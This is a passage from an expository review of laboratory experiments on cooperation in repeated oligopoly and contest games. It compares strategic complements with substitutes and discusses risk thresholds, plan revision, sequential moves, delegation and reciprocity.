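δ ≥ (60.14 − 41.94) / (60.14 − 27.71) = 0.56

The threshold is the same for both games, so this calculation predicts no difference between them. But it assumes each player is sure the other will cooperate. A player who is unsure also has to consider what happens if the other cheats.

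Mermer and colleagues simplify the game to two choices, full cooperation and the best reply to it. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

| Player 1's choice and player 2's choice | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 41.94 | 41.94 |
| Player 1 cheats, player 2 cooperates | 60.14 | 60.14 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 cheats | 5.89 | 10.71 |
| Both cheat | 34.90 | 18.17 |

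Against a partner who cheats, a player who cooperates instead of cheating earns 29.0 points less under complements but only 7.5 less under substitutes. Most of this gap comes from the last row, where both players cheat. Under complements, they both choose 17.4 and still do better than in the Nash equilibrium. Under substitutes, they both choose 10.6 and do much worse, so a player gives up less by cooperating.

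Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo proposed a stricter threshold in 2011 that takes this risk into account. If c is the payoff from mutual cooperation, b the payoff from cheating on a cooperator, a the payoff from being cheated and d the payoff when both cheat, players should cooperate only if

δ > (b − c + d − a) / (b − a)

This gives 0.87 for complements and 0.52 for substitutes. The continuation probability of 0.90 is just above the first threshold and well above the second. Mermer and colleagues also compare always cheating with a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The copying strategy is better under complements if the partner is at least 39 per cent likely to use it too, and under substitutes if the partner is at least about 4 per cent likely to.

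### Reconciling the two results

The gain from cheating on a cooperator is 18.2 points in every version, so it cannot explain why the two experiments had different results. The payoffs that make cooperation risky under complements were already present in the 30-round experiment, where complements did better, but those payoffs mattered to different degrees in the two experiments.

Mermer and colleagues speculate that students with one partner for 30 rounds could raise their choices gradually and see whether the partner followed, because they would lose little in one bad round compared with what they could still earn together. Students who expected about ten rounds with each partner had less time for this, so cooperation depended more on someone taking the risk at the start. This explanation fits the path of play in both experiments.

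The experiments also differ in how much experience the students had. In the first of the repeated games, full cooperation in the opening round was about equally common under complements and substitutes, and the gap appeared only as students met new partners. Students in the 30-round experiment played only one game, and their choices in its opening round did not differ significantly between complements and substitutes either. The experiments might therefore have disagreed less if those students had played several 30-round games.

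Mermer and colleagues mention a preliminary meta-analysis of quantity, price and similar experiments, in which complements favoured cooperation significantly more when the game had a known end. Games with a known end usually differ in other ways too, such as longer play with one partner, so the comparison does not show which feature matters.

The behaviour observed in an experiment can also depend on how long it runs. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) studies a quantity game in which players did not know the payoff function but saw everyone's output and profit after each period. Within 50 periods their markets had become highly competitive. After 100 periods output was falling, and it eventually dropped far below the Nash level. Players seem to have copied the most profitable rival at first, usually the one producing most, and later stopped. They therefore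 managed to cooperate even though their quantities were strategic substitutes, but an experiment of 30 or 50 periods would have missed this.

### A steeper slope or a larger gain from cheating

*Optimization Incentives in Dilemma Games with Strategic Complementarity* (Potters and Suetens, 2020) varied the slope and the gain from cheating separately in games with strategic complements. Fixed pairs of students in Copenhagen chose numbers from 0 to 10 for 30 rounds. In every game, the Nash choice was 2 and paid 76.6 points, and the cooperative choice was 8 and paid 117.3.

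| | Baseline | More to gain from cheating | Steeper best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26 | 20 | 28 |
| Slope of best replies | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost of missing the best reply by one unit | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain from cheating on a cooperator | 23.1 | 92.2 | 23.1 |
| Payoff of a cheated cooperator | 59.0 | −37.7 | 60.1 |
| Students choosing 8 in the first round | 12% | 4% | 32% |

Average choices were significantly higher with the steeper slope than in the baseline (p = 0.002), and average payoffs were about 11 per cent higher (p = 0.065). A fourth game combined the steep slope with payoffs that fell little when a player missed the best reply, and average choices were about as high as in the third game. The slope therefore seems to matter more than how sharply payoffs fall.

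Quadrupling the gain from cheating did not significantly change the average choice (p = 0.48), although students chose their best reply more often, especially towards the end. The cheated player's payoff also fell by almost 97 points without much effect on cooperation, which fits the idea that risk matters less when partners have 30 rounds together. But the comparison is between groups of only 13 and 10 pairs, and few pairs cooperated fully even in the baseline, which left little room for a decline. A 2018 meta-study by Mengel found that a larger gain from cheating does reduce cooperation in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

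### Plans that players cannot change

In *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018) had 288 students at Maastricht University play games with four possible actions and an unknown last round. Before each game, students committed to a programme that set their first action and their reply to each action the partner might take. They paid a small charge to depart from the programme for one round. Depending on the treatment, they could never rewrite the programme, could rewrite it only if the partner agreed, or could rewrite it freely for an even smaller charge. Each student played ten games, averaging about eight rounds, with partners drawn from a group of eight.

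The table shows how many students began with full cooperation in the last four games.

| Can players rewrite their programme? | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| No | 19.6% | 35.2% |
| Only if the partner agrees | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Yes | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When subjects could revise freely, cooperation more than doubled under complements but hardly changed under substitutes. As a result, cooperation was higher under substitutes without revision but higher under complements with free revision. Payoffs followed the same pattern, although the advantage of substitutes without revision was significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.044) and that of complements with free revision was not (p = 0.073).

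Standard theory predicts that letting players revise their plans has no effect, since a sufficiently detailed plan can include every later revision. Embrey and colleagues suggest that players fear being stuck with a plan that does not fit their partner's. They measure this fear by the largest regret a player could have about a plan. This regret is greater for cooperative plans under complements, and it falls when players can revise.

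A cooperator whose partner cheated earned the same in both games, so that payoff cannot explain the advantage of substitutes when players were unable to revise their choices. The payoff when both players cheated still differed, and cooperation remained riskier under complements by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo's stricter threshold. Mermer and colleagues therefore read this experiment as further evidence that risk matters most when players cannot easily revise their choices.

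The programmes also show how players planned to treat a partner who answered cooperation with a selfish best reply. Under substitutes, 22 to 37 per cent of programmes, depending on the treatment, responded with the most aggressive action, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent under complements.

### Leaders who choose quantities

*Stackelberg beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2001) compared markets in which one firm chose its quantity first with markets in which both firms chose at the same time. Total output was higher with a leader, as the theory predicts, whether players kept the same partner or met a new one each round. When both firms chose at the same time, players stayed close to the Nash equilibrium if their partners changed and partly colluded if they kept the same partner.

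Followers often produced more than their best reply to punish leaders who tried to exploit their position. Given how followers responded, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theory recommends.

The running quantity game shows why such punishment is effective. If the leader produces 1/2, the follower's best reply is 1/4, which gives the follower 0.063 and the leader 0.125. If the follower produces 1/3 instead, it loses 0.007, but the leader loses six times as much, 0.042, and is left with 0.083, less than the 0.111 it would earn in simultaneous play. Huck, Müller and Normann attribute this behaviour to a dislike of earning less than the other player.

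Firms have less reason to lead if they expect to be punished as leaders. In a 2006 study, Fonseca, Müller and Normann tested Hamilton and Slutsky's game, in which firms announce when they will move, and found little support for its predictions.

### Leaders who choose prices

In *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, Kübler and Müller (2001) ran a similar comparison with differentiated goods and randomly changing partners. Followers stated in advance what they would charge in response to each price the leader might set. Leaders charged more than firms that moved simultaneously, as predicted, but followers did not. Only followers gained from moving sequentially.

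In the running price game, a leader who charges $20.59 should earn 288.2, up from 277.8. If the follower instead stays at the Nash price of $16.67, the leader earns only 262.4, while the follower earns 330.1, just 2.4 less than with its best reply. A follower can therefore eliminate the leader's gain while giving up almost no profit. It may do this out of spite or a wish to win, but it may also not bother to find its exact best reply.

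Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2023), in *Sequential Price Setting*, tested a different kind of price competition, Varian's model, in which some buyers look for the lowest price and others do not compare prices. When firms set prices in sequence, both charge the monopoly price in the only symmetric equilibrium. The subjects' behaviour strongly supported the qualitative predictions, but a noticeable minority set low prices, as in a second, asymmetric equilibrium.

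#### An advantage where theory predicts none

In a contest between equals, a leader has no reason to deviate from the Nash effort, so the order of moves should not matter. *Competing for market shares* (2019) tested this with contests in which players divided a prize in proportion to their investments. But the second mover had an advantage. Many first movers invested less than predicted, apparently to encourage the second mover to invest less too.

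The first mover loses little by making such an invitation. In the earlier contest with unit costs of 1, both players exert effort of 0.25 in equilibrium and get a payoff of 0.25 each. If the first mover cuts its effort to 0.16 and the second mover best-replies, the first mover still gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.36. If the second mover matches the cut, both get 0.34.

### Owners who choose incentives

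The theory of managers' contracts predicts that owners will give their managers competitive incentives under substitutes and cooperative ones under complements. Potters tested this in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, using a two-stage game in which one group of subjects set incentives for another. The owners chose competitive incentives under substitutes, as predicted, but did not choose cooperative ones under complements, even though committing to them would have helped both sides.

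This result and the leadership experiments show that people do not reliably find a profitable commitment even when the slope makes one available. Complements had an advantage in the 30-round experiment because play was repeated, so players could respond to each other without planning the whole sequence in advance.

### Reciprocity and calculation

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish people who like to return a favour from people who cooperate because it raises their own earnings. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even a small chance of meeting a reciprocal partner can lead a selfish player to cooperate until near the end of a finite game. Both types would then make the same choices for most of the experiment.

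The last round helps show whether cooperation was strategic, because players can no longer gain from maintaining a reputation. Among the pairs that had reached full cooperation in the 30-round experiment, cooperation fell from an average of 0.93 in the second half to 0.23 in the last round under complements, and from 0.85 to −0.05 under substitutes. Potters and Suetens conclude that much of the cooperation in these pairs was strategic.

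Even these figures are hard to interpret. A selfish player who expects the partner to cooperate in the last round scores +0.30 under complements and −0.30 under substitutes, so a positive score under complements is not evidence of kindness. A selfish player who expects the partner to cheat in this way does best by choosing about 15 in both games, which scores +0.09. The observed average under substitutes could therefore come from some players who still cooperate and others who cheat, or from players with different expectations about their partners.

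In the Maastricht experiment, under strategic complements, 52 per cent of programmes answered full cooperation with full cooperation when players could revise freely, compared with 33 per cent when they could not revise. These programmes do not reveal players' motives either, because someone who values fairness and someone who wants to keep a profitable partnership going could both write one.

The followers' behavior in the leadership experiments is clearer evidence of motives beyond money. When partners change every round, a follower who punishes a leader gains little from that leader's later choices. A comparable test of cooperation under complements would use players who meet only once. Potters and Suetens leave open whether a steeper slope would still raise cooperation among such players.
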